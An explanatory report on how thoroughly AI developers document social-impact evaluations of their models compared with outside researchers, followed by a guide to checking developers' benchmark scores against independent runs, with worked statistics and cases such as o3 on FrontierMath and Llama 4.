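The search found no outside results on data and moderation labour, and only 15 of the 186 release reports contain anything on it. It may have missed some relevant work, because it looked for academic evaluations of models and its keywords for this topic were "moderation" and "labor". For example, it would probably have missed a newspaper investigation of what data labellers earn. But a wider search might not have found much either, because outsiders depend on developers and their contractors to disclose this information.

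### Differences between developers

Google has the highest average of the 54 developers, at 1.30, less than half of the maximum. About a fifth of the developers, including xAI and Tencent, average zero. The table shows six well-known companies.

| Developer | Releases | Average, all topics | Bias | Environmental cost | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 15 | 1.30 | 2.00 | 1.13 | 1.27 |
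| Meta | 8 | 1.18 | 1.50 | 2.75 | 0.50 |
| OpenAI | 17 | 0.74 | 1.47 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 0.51 | 1.22 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Mistral | 11 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| xAI | 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The overall averages conceal large differences between topics. Meta's average is close to Google's mainly because of its environmental reporting, and would drop to about 0.9 without that topic. Mistral is near the bottom overall but scores slightly higher than Google on unequal performance (1.36 to 1.33). OpenAI's average is almost 50% higher than Anthropic's, but the two companies are close on bias, and Anthropic is slightly ahead on sensitive content (1.33 to 1.29). Most of OpenAI's lead comes from unequal performance, privacy and environmental cost. For readers interested in a particular topic, the scores on that topic are more useful than the overall ranking.

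A zero means only that the raters found no evaluation in xAI's launch documents for any of its three releases, though xAI may still have run some.

The averages by type of organisation don't neatly fit the idea that commercial pressure leads to thin reports. Nonprofits and companies both average 0.56, while universities average 0.77 and government-affiliated developers 0.36. Only eight of the releases came from universities, 11 from government-affiliated developers and 12 from nonprofits, so a few reports could change the order.

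Outside attention is uneven too. Researchers test GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3 most often, followed by several versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Reuel and colleagues attribute this to popularity. The models of Ant Group, the Abu Dhabi company G42 and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence each have a single outside result, on sensitive content. Ant Group's own release report scored zero on every topic. The outside average of 2.64 is no reassurance about a model like this, because it measures only the detail of tests that were run.

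### Changes over time

Reuel and colleagues conclude that developers' reporting has declined, especially on environmental impact and bias. The evidence is strong for environmental impact. Both releases from the last quarter of 2021 scored the maximum of 3 in this category. The average was about 1.6 in 2022, between 0.6 and 0.7 in 2023 and 2024, and below 0.3 in the first nine months of 2025. In the third quarter of 2025, 11 releases scored a total of two points, so at least nine scored 0. A developer can score 1 just by naming its processors and the length of the training run, so most had stopped publishing even that.

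The early averages are based on few models, however, since only 31 of the 186 releases came out before April 2023. Different developers were also active then, so an average could fall because companies became more secretive or because secretive companies started releasing models. To separate the two, Reuel and colleagues also compared successive releases by the same developer. Meta reported bias tests in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Google's and Anthropic's reporting changed in a similar way.

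The decline in bias reporting is less certain, because it depends on where the series ends. Release reports averaged 1.00 on bias in the third quarter of 2023 and 0.23 a year later. In the third quarter of 2025 the average was 1.09, the highest since early 2023.

Reporting on most other topics also rose in that quarter. The average across all topics rose from 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025, its lowest since early 2022, to 0.66 in the third. Sensitive content rose from 0.55 to 1.36 and privacy from zero to 0.64. Environmental cost fell again, and labour stayed at zero.

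It is too early to call this a recovery. The third quarter had only 11 releases, down from 22 in the second, and their reports earned 51 points in total. A single report can earn up to 21 points, three for each topic, so two or three thorough reports could account for most of the rise. The quarter does show that the fall wasn't steady, and a projection of the trend from June 2025 would have been wrong by September.

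### What the regression adds

The gap between developers and outsiders might partly reflect which models each side wrote about. If outsiders concentrated on models from a certain year or country, for example, the averages would mix the effect of authorship with the effect of date or place. Reuel and colleagues used an ordinal regression to separate them. It estimates the effect of a developer reporting its own results, after allowing for the model's developer, country and region, the type of organisation, the year, and whether the model is open (anyone can download it).

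The regression treats a result's level of detail as the sum of contributions from all these factors. It makes separate estimates for each topic, so the many results on sensitive content don't outweigh the other topics the way they do in the overall average.

The estimates are log-odds ratios, which need converting before they mean much. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For bias, the estimate for first-party results is −3.64. Raising the number e (about 2.718) to that power turns it into a ratio of odds:

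e^(−3.64) ≈ 0.026 ≈ 1/38

The odds that a developer's result gets a higher score are therefore about 38 times lower than the odds for an outsider's result on a comparable model. The probability is also lower, but by less than a factor of 38. For example, if 95% of outside results on bias score a 3, the odds are 19 to 1. Dividing by 38 gives odds of 0.5 to 1 for a developer's result, or a 33% chance of a 3.

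The table converts all seven estimates the same way. Given the data and the regression's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies within the range.

| Topic | Log-odds ratio | Developer's odds of a higher score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal performance | −4.66 | 106 times lower | 57 to 207 times lower |
| Privacy | −4.55 | 94 times lower | 48 to 195 times lower |
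| Sensitive content | −3.93 | 51 times lower | 36 to 72 times lower |
| Bias | −3.64 | 38 times lower | 24 to 61 times lower |
| Environmental cost | −2.92 | 18 times lower | 10 to 34 times lower |
| Financial cost | −2.22 | 9 times lower | 6 to 15 times lower |
| Data and moderation labour | −0.03 | About the same | 23 times lower to 11 times higher |

The gap between release reports and outside studies is narrowest for the two costs. One likely reason is that outside evaluators depend on developers for much of the information, so their studies can't be much more detailed than the developers' own reports.

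Reuel and colleagues' estimates support a gap on six of the seven topics, though they write that it persists across all seven. The exception is labour, where the range runs from a large disadvantage for developers to a large advantage because there are no outside results to compare with the developers' reports. In a later check that adjusts for the raters, they give a 98% probability that developers also do worse on labour, but without outside results that figure must depend on the assumptions built into the regression. The correct conclusion is that almost nobody reports on labour.

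For the other six topics, the direction of the result is secure, but its size is less certain. Reuel and colleagues reran the regression with different assumptions. When they assumed large effects were less likely, the estimate for bias shrank slightly, from odds 38 times lower to 35 times lower. When they let the effects of the other factors vary by developer, it grew to about 77 times lower. Developers are still far behind on all six topics in both versions, but 38 is only one of several defensible figures for bias.

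The regression also assumes that a single number for each topic applies at every step of the scale, whether from no mention to a vague one or from a bare result to a full account. Developers that test for bias but describe the test badly and developers that leave bias out of their reports both lower the estimate, so it doesn't show which group is more common.

The other factors matter much less. The odds of a higher score on financial cost are about twice as high for open models as for closed ones. The odds of a higher score on environmental cost are about four times as high for models from universities and nonprofits as for those from companies. Reuel and colleagues suggest that open developers have stronger norms of transparency. But these estimates include outside results as well as release reports, and outsiders can run open models on their own machines and measure the resources they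 use. Some of the extra detail on open models may therefore come from outsiders.

### Newer evidence

The ratings end with models released in the third quarter of 2025. Nobody appears to have repeated them for the following year's release reports, so it is unknown whether the improvement in that quarter lasted. Two newer projects address related topics, but neither rates reports on a 0-to-3 scale.

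EvalEval's *A reporting layer*, the live page of the Evaluation Cards tool by Reuel, Chim and colleagues, counts 134,652 scores, of which 92% are third-party and 8% first-party. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that 68% of the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards were internal. The shares differ because the tool gathers scores from public databases and leaderboards, where one operator may test hundreds of models, while the other project counts only the evaluations that developers cited in their own documents. Outside scores are plentiful, but a customer who reads only the system card will mostly see the developer's own tests.

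The tool's figures also qualify the high marks that outsiders received in the main study. According to EvalEval, 78% of the scores lack at least one detail of the set-up. Even if every first-party score were among these, about three quarters of the third-party scores would still be incomplete. Peer-reviewed papers on bias may describe their methods well, but readers can't assume that an outside score on a leaderboard comes with the same detail.

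## Working out what explains the gap

Developers' reports average 0.77 for detail and outsiders' reports 2.64. This gap doesn't show that developers' results are less reliable, because the scores rate how much a report contains, and a report with little detail can still be accurate. The low scores could be a warning sign if developers usually leave out detail when they have something to hide. Judging that requires knowing what causes the gap, and part of it comes from the way Reuel and colleagues counted.

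### How the two averages differ

Release reports get a 0 for every topic they leave out, while outside sources get scores only for the topics they evaluated. Suppose a developer and a university group each publish the same excellent account of a bias test and nothing else. The university's account adds a single 3 to the outside average, while the developer's adds a 3 and six zeros to the developers' average, a mean of 0.43 per topic.

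Counting the zeros makes sense for some purposes. Customers want to know what a system card covers, and a developer is responsible for its whole model in a way that no outside researcher is. But the zeros distort an average meant to show how well developers describe the tests they do report. The EvalEval Coalition's Evaluation Cards tool leaves a cell empty if a developer published no score, and an average calculated that way would leave out the missing scores.

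The regression doesn't remove the difference either, because it uses the same zeros.

Reuel and colleagues also give outside averages for each developer's models in which a topic that no outsider tested counts as zero. By this stricter rule, outside work on Google's models averages 2.11, against 1.30 for Google's own release reports. For Anthropic the figures are 1.66 and 0.51. On some little-known models, outside work scores lower than the developer's own report. Outside work on EuroLLM averages 0.29, against 0.71 for the report from the European consortium behind it. For G42's model the figures are 0.43 and 0.86. The rule still favors outside work on large developers, because a paper on one Google model is enough to give a topic a score for all 15 of Google's releases.

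### How much of the gap is silence

The published tables allow a rough estimate. The arithmetic below isn't a finding of Reuel and colleagues, though all the inputs are theirs.

The 186 release reports have 1,302 scores between them (186 × 7). About two thirds of these, 873, are zeros. The other 429 add up to roughly 731 points, which gives two averages:

- with the zeros: 731 ÷ 1,302 ≈ 0.56
- without the zeros: 731 ÷ 429 ≈ 1.70

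Third-party evaluations average 2.64, which is 2.08 points above the 0.56 average for developers' release reports. This comparison uses release reports alone, so it starts from 0.56 instead of the better-known 0.77. Leaving out the zeros, which are given when a topic isn't addressed, closes 1.14 points of the gap. The other 0.94 remains because developers give less detail even when they address a topic. On this calculation, about 55% of the gap comes from topics left unaddressed and about 45% from thin reporting.

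The split depends on which cause is removed first. If developers covered no new topics but described the ones they already cover as fully as outsiders do, their average would rise only to 0.87. Silence would account for the remaining 1.77 points, or about 85% of the gap. Silence is therefore the larger part by either method, and 55% is the cautious estimate. Some of the zeros don't reflect complete silence, however, because the raters also gave a 0 for general statements such as a commitment to fairness.

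The tables list 1,522 first-party results, but the counts in the text add up to 1,493 (1,302 at release and 191 later). The extra 29 must be later results, because 186 reports on seven topics can't produce more than 1,302 scores, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the breakdown. Reuel and colleagues have released their dataset, so a recount could replace these rounded figures with exact ones.

The finding that developers' reports are less detailed doesn't depend on comparing averages, which can mislead when a scale only ranks reports. If none of the 429 scores for developers' reports is a zero, their average of 1.70 means that at most 35% of them can be 3s, compared with at least 64% of the scores for outsiders' reports.

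The table applies the same method to each topic. The outside averages are ranges because the published totals combine outsiders' results with results that developers published later.

| Topic | Release reports with something on it | Average of those reports | Outside average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 61 | 2.1 | 2.8 to 3.0 |
| Unequal performance | 65 | 2.0 | 2.9 to 3.0 |
| Sensitive content | 93 | 1.8 | 2.6 to 2.8 |
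| Environmental cost | 77 | 1.6 | 2.4 to 2.8 |
| Privacy | 32 | 1.6 | 2.4 to 2.6 |
| Data and moderation labour | 15 | 1.5 | No results |
| Financial cost | 86 | 1.2 | About 1.0 |

Developer reports that address bias score 2.1 on average, a little above the level for a concrete result. The developers' overall average on the topic is only 0.7, mainly because 125 reports don't address it at all. On financial cost, the gap disappears when reports that score zero are excluded, and developers score slightly higher than third parties. Their scores are still low, though. The 86 developer reports that address cost earned about 100 points in total, so at least 72 of them must have scored only 1.

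### Different kinds of document

The remaining 0.94 points may partly reflect the type of document, since the outside papers had passed peer review and the release material included blog posts and press releases. A paper on stereotypes has plenty of space for its one subject, while a system card covers dozens and does not have to pass outside review. The same person could run one test and score a 3 for reporting it in a paper but a 2 for reporting it in a system card.

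Peer review can't explain the whole gap, because leaderboards didn't have to pass it. But academic publishing also selects work in ways that no search rule controls. Researchers can choose models they have access to and topics with established tests, and they can abandon a study that goes badly.

A few rules favoured developers. If a developer had revised a document, the raters used the latest version, so an addendum written months after launch could raise a release report's score. If a report explicitly relied on earlier documentation, the raters scored the two together. These rules probably narrowed the gap, though nobody has measured by how much.

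The closest thing to a control is the set of results developers publish about their own models after the release report, since the same developer is reporting in a different kind of document. Reuel and colleagues found these later results more detailed than release reports, but they call this observation preliminary because it rests on only 191 results.

Their totals imply that these later results average between 2.0 and 2.2, depending on which of the two counts is right. That is well above the 1.70 for release reports that address a topic. However, the later results cover a different mix of topics. Over 40% concern sensitive content, and only three concern financial cost, where almost everybody scores badly. With that mix, the release reports would average about 1.85, so the improvement shrinks to 0.2 or 0.3 points. Outsiders' results still average about half a point higher than developers'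 later ones.

The kind of document therefore seems to matter, but it doesn't explain the whole difference between developers and outsiders. Developers' later publications are a weak control, because developers also choose which results go into them. A company with embarrassing bias results at launch doesn't have to publish them in a journal the following year. In some of the later work, developers also tested their own models alongside other companies' models, and they may have described their methods carefully because they expected rivals to read them.

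### Reasons given in interviews

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people for about half an hour each in September and October 2025, and asked why reporting looked the way it did. They describe the group as representatives of model developers, but they list five people from companies, two from nonprofits, a doctoral student, a university researcher and an employee of a civil society organisation. Seven of the ten were in the United States.

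The most direct answers came from people at companies. One who works on model design said bias gets reasonable consideration but isn't a priority, and that in the current political climate "it's something we downplay". Another, who develops evaluations, said the environment had become a touchy subject and companies didn't want to look bad, "so they just don't report anything". These are two anonymous remarks, but they go against the employers' interests, so they are more credible than denials would have been.

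Fear of embarrassment can't be the only cause, because developers report most often on sensitive content, and a chatbot that produces hate speech is at least as embarrassing as a large electricity bill. The designer's other explanation fits better, that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". A business customer may well refuse a chatbot that might insult its clients, but is less likely to refuse one because of what its data labellers earned. A third company interviewee gave similar reasons for testing, which were to comply with regulation and to reduce risk so that a company can decide how much of it to accept.

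Privacy fits this explanation less well, since business customers presumably care about it, yet 83% of release reports contain nothing on it. Legal risk may be part of the reason. Reuel and colleagues suggest that developers have been slow to adopt standard documentation for datasets because it could expose unlawful use of training data. A thorough test of whether a model repeats private or copyrighted text could also expose such use.

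Interviewees also mentioned practical obstacles. One at a nonprofit cited a shortage of researchers to do social impact evaluations. That is a believable reason for not doing a bias study, which takes time and expertise. It is a less believable reason for not reporting environmental impact, because one sentence about the processors and the length of training is enough to score a 1. Universities and nonprofits also score more than twice as high as companies on environmental impact (1.50 and 1.33, against 0.59), though they generally have less money.

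Interviewees also complained that evaluation methods are weak. One at a company said that most of the social impact topics lack meaningful evaluations, and the university researcher said that some biases depend so much on context that no test for them exists. Both may be right about particular cases, but outsiders have published hundreds of detailed results on bias, so developers who wanted to report something had methods to use.

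The interviews show what some insiders believe but not how common each reason is, as Reuel and colleagues acknowledge. They recruited people through their own contacts and participants' recommendations, so the group probably leans towards people who already care about these evaluations. The interviewers also showed participants charts of the reporting trends before asking for an explanation, which encouraged them to explain a problem rather than question whether there was one. One author chose which quotations to include.

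### The case for saying less

Besides avoiding embarrassment, developers have legitimate reasons to keep reports brief, one of which is that details can be misused. A full account of a biological weapons test might include the questions that drew dangerous answers from a model. The same concern could in principle apply to two of the seven topics. A detailed privacy report might teach readers how to extract personal data from a model, and a report on sensitive content might include the prompts that defeat its filters. But a report can describe the number of prompts, the scoring and the limitations without printing the prompts, and still earn a 3.

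Keeping the questions private can also improve a test, because later models are less likely to have memorised them.

The argument from trade secrets is stronger. If a developer discloses how many processors it used and for how long, outsiders can estimate the emissions, but competitors can use the same figures to estimate what the model cost and how efficiently the company trains. Commercial secrecy could therefore explain much of why developers don't disclose energy, cost and training data. It doesn't explain why two thirds of release reports omit bias, because a competitor gains little from learning how often a model calls nurses "she", and anyone with access to the model can measure this.

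Developers can also argue that a flawed measurement is worse than none, and Reuel and colleagues themselves provide some support for this. They warn that a bias test limited to men and women ignores non-binary people, and that an average can hide harm to people who belong to two disadvantaged groups. They also note that automatic classifiers for toxic language flag too much or too little, while human reviewers are slow and may suffer from reading the material. Researchers also disagree about what to count in a model's carbon footprint.

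When a developer tests whether a model performs equally well for different people, the number of groups to compare grows quickly. Five characteristics with four categories each produce 1,024 groups, and many of them will have too few examples for a meaningful result. A company that declines to publish a single fairness score may therefore understand the subject better than one that publishes it.

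A developer that believed this could write, "We don't report a bias score because we don't trust the available tests." Saying so would take little effort, reveal no secret and endanger nobody. Reuel and colleagues found no such admission. If doubts about the methods were the main reason for the 873 zeros, a few developers would probably have mentioned them. A lawyer might advise against the admission because it could be quoted in court or in the press, but then the reason for the silence would be legal or reputational.

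### Facts that only developers have

Outside researchers can fill some of the gaps that developers leave, and they have largely done so for bias. Gaps on energy, cost, training data and labour are beyond their reach because the important facts aren't visible in a model's answers.

An estimate of the emissions from training shows how much depends on disclosure. In simplified form, the calculation is:

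emissions = number of processors × hours × power per processor × carbon emitted per unit of electricity

Suppose a developer discloses that it trained a model on 512 processors for 20 days, and that each drew half a kilowatt. Training used 122,880 kilowatt-hours. If the local power stations emit 50 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, training emitted about 6 tonnes. At 700 grams, the total is 86 tonnes. An outsider can't tell which figure is right without knowing where the data centre is, and can't calculate either without the number of processors. A complete estimate would also have to include cooling, failed training runs and the manufacture of the hardware.

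Outsiders can measure how much electricity an open model uses to answer questions, but not how much was used to train it. They can't measure the electricity used to answer questions by a closed model that runs only in the developer's data centres.

Financial cost is similar. An outsider can calculate what a customer pays to complete a task, but that price may include a large profit or be less than the developer spends. The developer's accounts and contracts show its costs, including hardware, salaries and payments to data labellers.

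Outsiders can more easily show that something was in a model's training data than that it wasn't. If a researcher gets a model to repeat someone's private address, the address was very probably in the training data. But it may still be there even if the researcher tries a thousand prompts and fails. The developer can check by searching the data directly, provided it kept good records.

Labour is the hardest topic for outsiders. They can't tell from a model's answers how many people labelled its data, which countries those people lived in, what they earned or how much violent material they had to read. Journalists and academics can establish that some workers were badly treated by interviewing them, but only the developer and its contractors could supply the totals. Developers can't blame a lack of methods for leaving this out, because Reuel and colleagues list several existing standards for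 this kind of work, including the Fairwork principles from the Oxford Internet Institute and guidelines from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit. A developer could report how well its contractors meet either.

### Silence and false reporting

The ratings can't show whether a developer that reported no result skipped the test or withheld the result. The interviewers' guide included a question about tests that companies had run but not reported. The remark about companies that "just don't report anything" on the environment could describe either situation. The difference matters to customers because a developer that withheld a result may know a great deal about a problem it would have missed by skipping the test.

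There is still good evidence that developers are selective about what they report. Meta reported its emissions in detail release after release but wrote nothing about labour. Google, Meta and Anthropic all reported less on some topics than they once had, so they were probably able to report more. People in the industry say they choose topics for commercial and political reasons.

There is no comparable evidence here that developers publish false numbers. The raters never compared a reported score with a second run of the same test, and no interviewee quoted on the reasons for poor reporting described a fabricated result. The 2.08-point gap would be just as large if every number in the release reports were correct.

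Selective reporting can mislead readers even then. A developer might run four bias tests, find that its model gives stereotyped answers 5%, 8%, 30% and 34% of the time, and publish only the first two results, with complete and accurate descriptions. The raters would give its report a 3 for bias, and a reader would put the rate at about 6.5%, although the average over all four tests is about 19%. An outsider who reran the two published tests would confirm both numbers, and would find the problem only by running a test the developer had left out.

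## Checking a developer's scores against outside runs

An outsider can check a published score by rerunning the test, but usually nobody has done so. In the data behind the Evaluation Cards tool, Reuel, Chim and colleagues found that 98.2% of the combinations of a model and a benchmark had results from only one party. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and found that only eight included a third-party evaluation.

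Readers looking for a second score can start with the "Who reports what" section of a model's page in the tool. This section separates the developer's results from everyone else's, according to the EvalEval Coalition. In the coalition's example, 69% of a leading model's results are third-party, but some test categories have only first-party results.

### Matching the two tests

Two scores on the same benchmark are comparable only if the tests match in six respects. Several of the examples here come from *Why benchmarking is hard* by Epoch AI, a research institute that runs many benchmarks itself.

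1. The model version. A developer may have tested an early version that it never released, or a larger model with a similar name.
2. The reasoning effort, which is how much work the model does on a problem before it answers. Many models have low, medium and high settings.
3. The harness. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, a change of harness alone makes a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model.
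4. The task set. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because it had technical difficulties with the rest.
5. The number of attempts. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has a 34% chance of solving it at least once in eight.
6. The scoring rule. Some tests use a second model to grade the answers, and the choice of grader can change the score.

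Scores can differ more between harnesses than between competing models. Reported MMLU scores for Meta's LLaMA 65B include both 63.7 and 48.8, and *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap to different harnesses. The paper also reports that a harness can help one model and hurt another. Compared with the same alternative harness, Anthropic's Claude Code substantially raised the accuracy of one version of Claude Opus on CORE-Bench Hard and lowered that of another. Epoch therefore recommends a standard harness for comparing models, and the best available product for finding out what a model can do. If a developer uses the best product and an outsider uses a standard harness, their scores will differ, though both can be correct.

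Even a simple test can be run in different ways. GPQA-Diamond is a fixed set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Epoch compared four widely used programs for running it and found that each words its instructions differently, and that their default temperatures range from 0 to 1.

An outsider's score can also be too low because of a fault in the connection to the model. Outsiders often reach open-weight models through companies that rent out computing power, and Epoch found that some of these companies return empty or cut-off answers. If the harness marks those answers as wrong, the model's score drops. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports that scores on one test differed by 23 percentage points between its own interface and a standard one. Such problems are worst just after a release, when outsiders are most eager to publish, so early outside scores for open-weight models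 deserve some suspicion too.

As a precaution, evaluators can reproduce a score the developer has already published before running anything new. Batzner and colleagues showed the value of this when they reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a testing project at Stanford, and compared the answers with HELM's official records. On one benchmark, the two runs used entirely different questions despite identical instructions, because the order of the rows in the data had changed. On another, the official records for a model called Pythia contained empty answers, which scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers and low scores.

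Often readers can't match the tests, because the evaluators published few or none of their settings. Reuel, Chim and colleagues looked at 180 combinations of model and benchmark with both a first-party and a third-party result. The third-party records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the first-party records contained none. Without the settings, a reader can't conclude much from a difference between two scores.

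The same problem affects comparisons within a single release report. *The novelty exposed* found that 22 of the 40 reports had copied some or all of their rivals' scores from other documents, and only eight had rerun the rival models under one set-up. A new model's three-point lead on a chart may therefore be due entirely to differences in harness.

### Ruling out chance

If the tests match, the remaining difference may still be luck. The questions in a benchmark are a sample of those its designers could have asked, and a model would have scored a little differently on another sample. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. When every answer is either right or wrong, the formula is:

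standard error of a score = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of questions the model got right and n is the number of questions. If a model gets 80% of GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions right, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 198), or about 2.8 percentage points.

For two scores on separate sets of questions, the errors combine:

standard error of a difference = √(first standard error² + second standard error²)

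If the two runs measured the same ability, the scores would differ by more than two standard errors only about one time in 20. The table shows how large a gap must be to exceed that threshold when both scores are near 80%.

| Number of questions | Example | Standard error of one score | Gap of two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | OTIS-AIME 2025, a school mathematics test | 7.3 points | 20.7 points |
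| 198 | GPQA-Diamond | 2.8 points | 8.0 points |
| 500 | SWE-bench Verified | 1.8 points | 5.1 points |
| 10,000 | A very large test | 0.4 points | 1.1 points |

Many of the differences that decide rankings are smaller than this. When Epoch varied the instructions and temperature for OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a range Epoch judged consistent with chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which adapts these formulas to language models, recommends that developers publish a standard error with every score.

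The simple formula assumes separate sets of questions, so it overstates the uncertainty if both organisations used exactly the same ones. A set that happens to be hard then lowers both scores equally, so it can't explain a difference between them. Suppose a developer reports 170 right answers out of 198 and an outsider gets 160. The gap is 5.1 percentage points, and the simple formula gives a standard error of 3.7 points, so the gap could easily be chance. But suppose the question-by-question results show that the developer's run got 12 questions right that the outsider's got wrong, and the reverse happened on two. A paired calculation, which uses those 14 disagreements, gives a standard error of 1.9 points. The gap is now 2.7 standard errors, which is hard to put down to chance. The paired method is much better at detecting small inflation, but it needs results for individual questions,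 which Batzner and colleagues note are rare in published evaluations.

The formula can also make a score look too precise if repeated answers to the same question are counted as separate questions. For example, if an evaluator asks each of 198 questions 16 times, entering all 3,168 answers as n gives a standard error of 0.7 points instead of 2.8. The correct method, called clustering, treats all the answers to one question as a group. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, cites work in which clustered standard errors were more than three times as large as the simple ones.

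### A worked case: o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems created by Epoch. OpenAI claimed in December 2024 that its o3 model had solved 25% of them, and Epoch released its own results on 18 April 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*). Epoch's figure was around 10% (BusinessGhana, *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*).

Epoch tested o3 on 290 problems. It thought OpenAI might have used an earlier set of 180, though it offered this only as a possibility. On those numbers, the calculation is:

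- OpenAI's score: √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 180) ≈ 3.2 points
- Epoch's score: √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 290) ≈ 1.8 points
- the difference: √(3.2² + 1.8²) ≈ 3.7 points
- the gap: 15 ÷ 3.7 ≈ 4.1 standard errors

Chance would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in 10,000 comparisons. The two sets probably overlap, so the formula for separate sets isn't quite right, but overlap would normally make chance an even less likely explanation. Something about the tests or the model must have differed.

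Several differences could explain the gap between the scores. Besides the problem sets, Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness or allowed the model more computing power. The model had also changed. TechCrunch reports that ARC Prize, a foundation that had tested o3 on its own benchmark before release, said the public o3 was a different model and that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested. The number of attempts is unknown.

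If the newer set includes all 180 of the older problems, the choice of problems can't explain the whole gap, and the model or its set-up must account for some of it. The newer set has 300 problems, of which Epoch published 10 and kept 290 private, according to Epoch's description, which Our World in Data reproduces. The released o3 solved about 29 of the 290. Even if all 29 came from the older set, and o3 would have solved the 10 published problems too, it would have solved only 39 of the 180, or 22%. OpenAI's claim requires 45. The assumption that the newer set includes all the older problems could be wrong, because Epoch may have replaced or corrected some between the two versions.

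Set-up can have an effect this large. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a commentary on the claim, reports that o3-mini, a smaller model, scored 20% when it had eight tries at each problem and 32% when it could write and run Python code. The second score is higher than the one OpenAI had announced for the larger model.

OpenAI's December results also included a lower-bound score, which BusinessGhana notes was in line with what Epoch later found, so both organisations may have reported their own tests accurately. But OpenAI's highest score got the attention, and a customer who expected the released o3 to solve a quarter of the problems would have overestimated it.

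A more damaging explanation would be that OpenAI had trained the model on the test, which it had the opportunity to do. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems and could see the questions and solutions for all but 50. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), the two organisations kept their partnership secret until the o3 announcement and had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the problems. The 10% result is some evidence against such training, since a model that had memorised the solutions should have done better when Epoch tested it. This evidence is weaker for the version OpenAI tested in December, which nobody else could run on FrontierMath.

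The 50 withheld problems could provide a direct check, because a model trained on the others should do much worse on these. But the standard error of a 25% score on 50 problems is about 6 points, so only a large difference would be convincing.

Many of the benchmark's problems later turned out to be flawed. Epoch AI, which has since issued a second version, puts the original's error rate at 43% in the first three tiers of difficulty and 40% in the fourth. When it combines old scores with those from other benchmarks, it rescales them so that the highest score possible on the flawed version counts as 100%. If no model could get credit for a flawed problem, the highest possible score in the first three tiers was 57%, and o3's scores of 25% and 10% become about 44% and 18%. The gap and the standard errors grow by the same factor, so the gap is still about four standard errors. The flawed problems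 therefore don't explain the disagreement, but they do mean that neither original score was a good measure of how much of the mathematics o3 could do.

### Choosing the best of several results

A developer can also get a flattering score by taking an unchanged test many times. *The Benchmark Trap* quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, on the company's Llama 4 models, released in April 2025. He said the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If so, each score could have been accurate for the model that produced it, but no single model would have achieved them all. An outsider could discover this only by running one released version on every benchmark.

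*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes a similar practice on Chatbot Arena, LMArena's leaderboard, which relies on users' votes. LMArena let a few companies privately test several versions of a model and withdraw any scores they didn't want to publish. Meta tested 27 versions before launching Llama 4.

If a company tests 27 equally good versions of a model, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors above the true level through luck alone. A reader who applied the usual significance test to that score might take it for a real improvement. Meta's 27 versions were presumably not equally good, so some of the best one's advantage may have been real. Rerunning that version would show how much, because the luck in its first score wouldn't carry over to the second.

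The companies also gained from seeing the data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that even limited extra data from Chatbot Arena could improve a model's results on a test of similar questions by up to 112% in relative terms, without making the model better in general. The leaderboard operator was independent of the developers and ran the votes itself, so the results were third-party, but the developers still influenced them by choosing which versions to show.

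Developers can also select favorable results on a smaller scale, without intending to deceive. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search, with many plausible instructions. For most models, the published score was above the median across those instructions, probably because developers reported scores from the instruction that had worked best during development. An outsider who copies that instruction will confirm the score, but a customer who writes a different one will probably get a lower score. A test is therefore worth running twice, once with the developer's settings to check the published score and once with ordinary settings to see how much the score depends on the developer's settings.

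### Cases where the scores agree

The best evidence that developers usually report accurate numbers is Epoch AI's comparison of scores on the GPQA-Diamond benchmark. For the best model it had tested from each of eight companies, Epoch AI compared the published score with the score from its own test.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Difference (points) | Epoch's standard error (points) |
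|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

No difference between a developer's score and the outside run is larger than one standard error, and Epoch concludes that systematic exaggeration is rare. Meta's model has the largest positive difference, but chance could easily explain it.

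Mistral published no score, so Epoch substituted one from an outside evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. That leaves seven scores published by developers. The published score is higher in six of these seven cases, and across all seven it is higher by an average of 1.1 points. If errors were equally likely in either direction, at least six of the seven would fall on the same side about one time in eight, so this is at most a hint of mild inflation.

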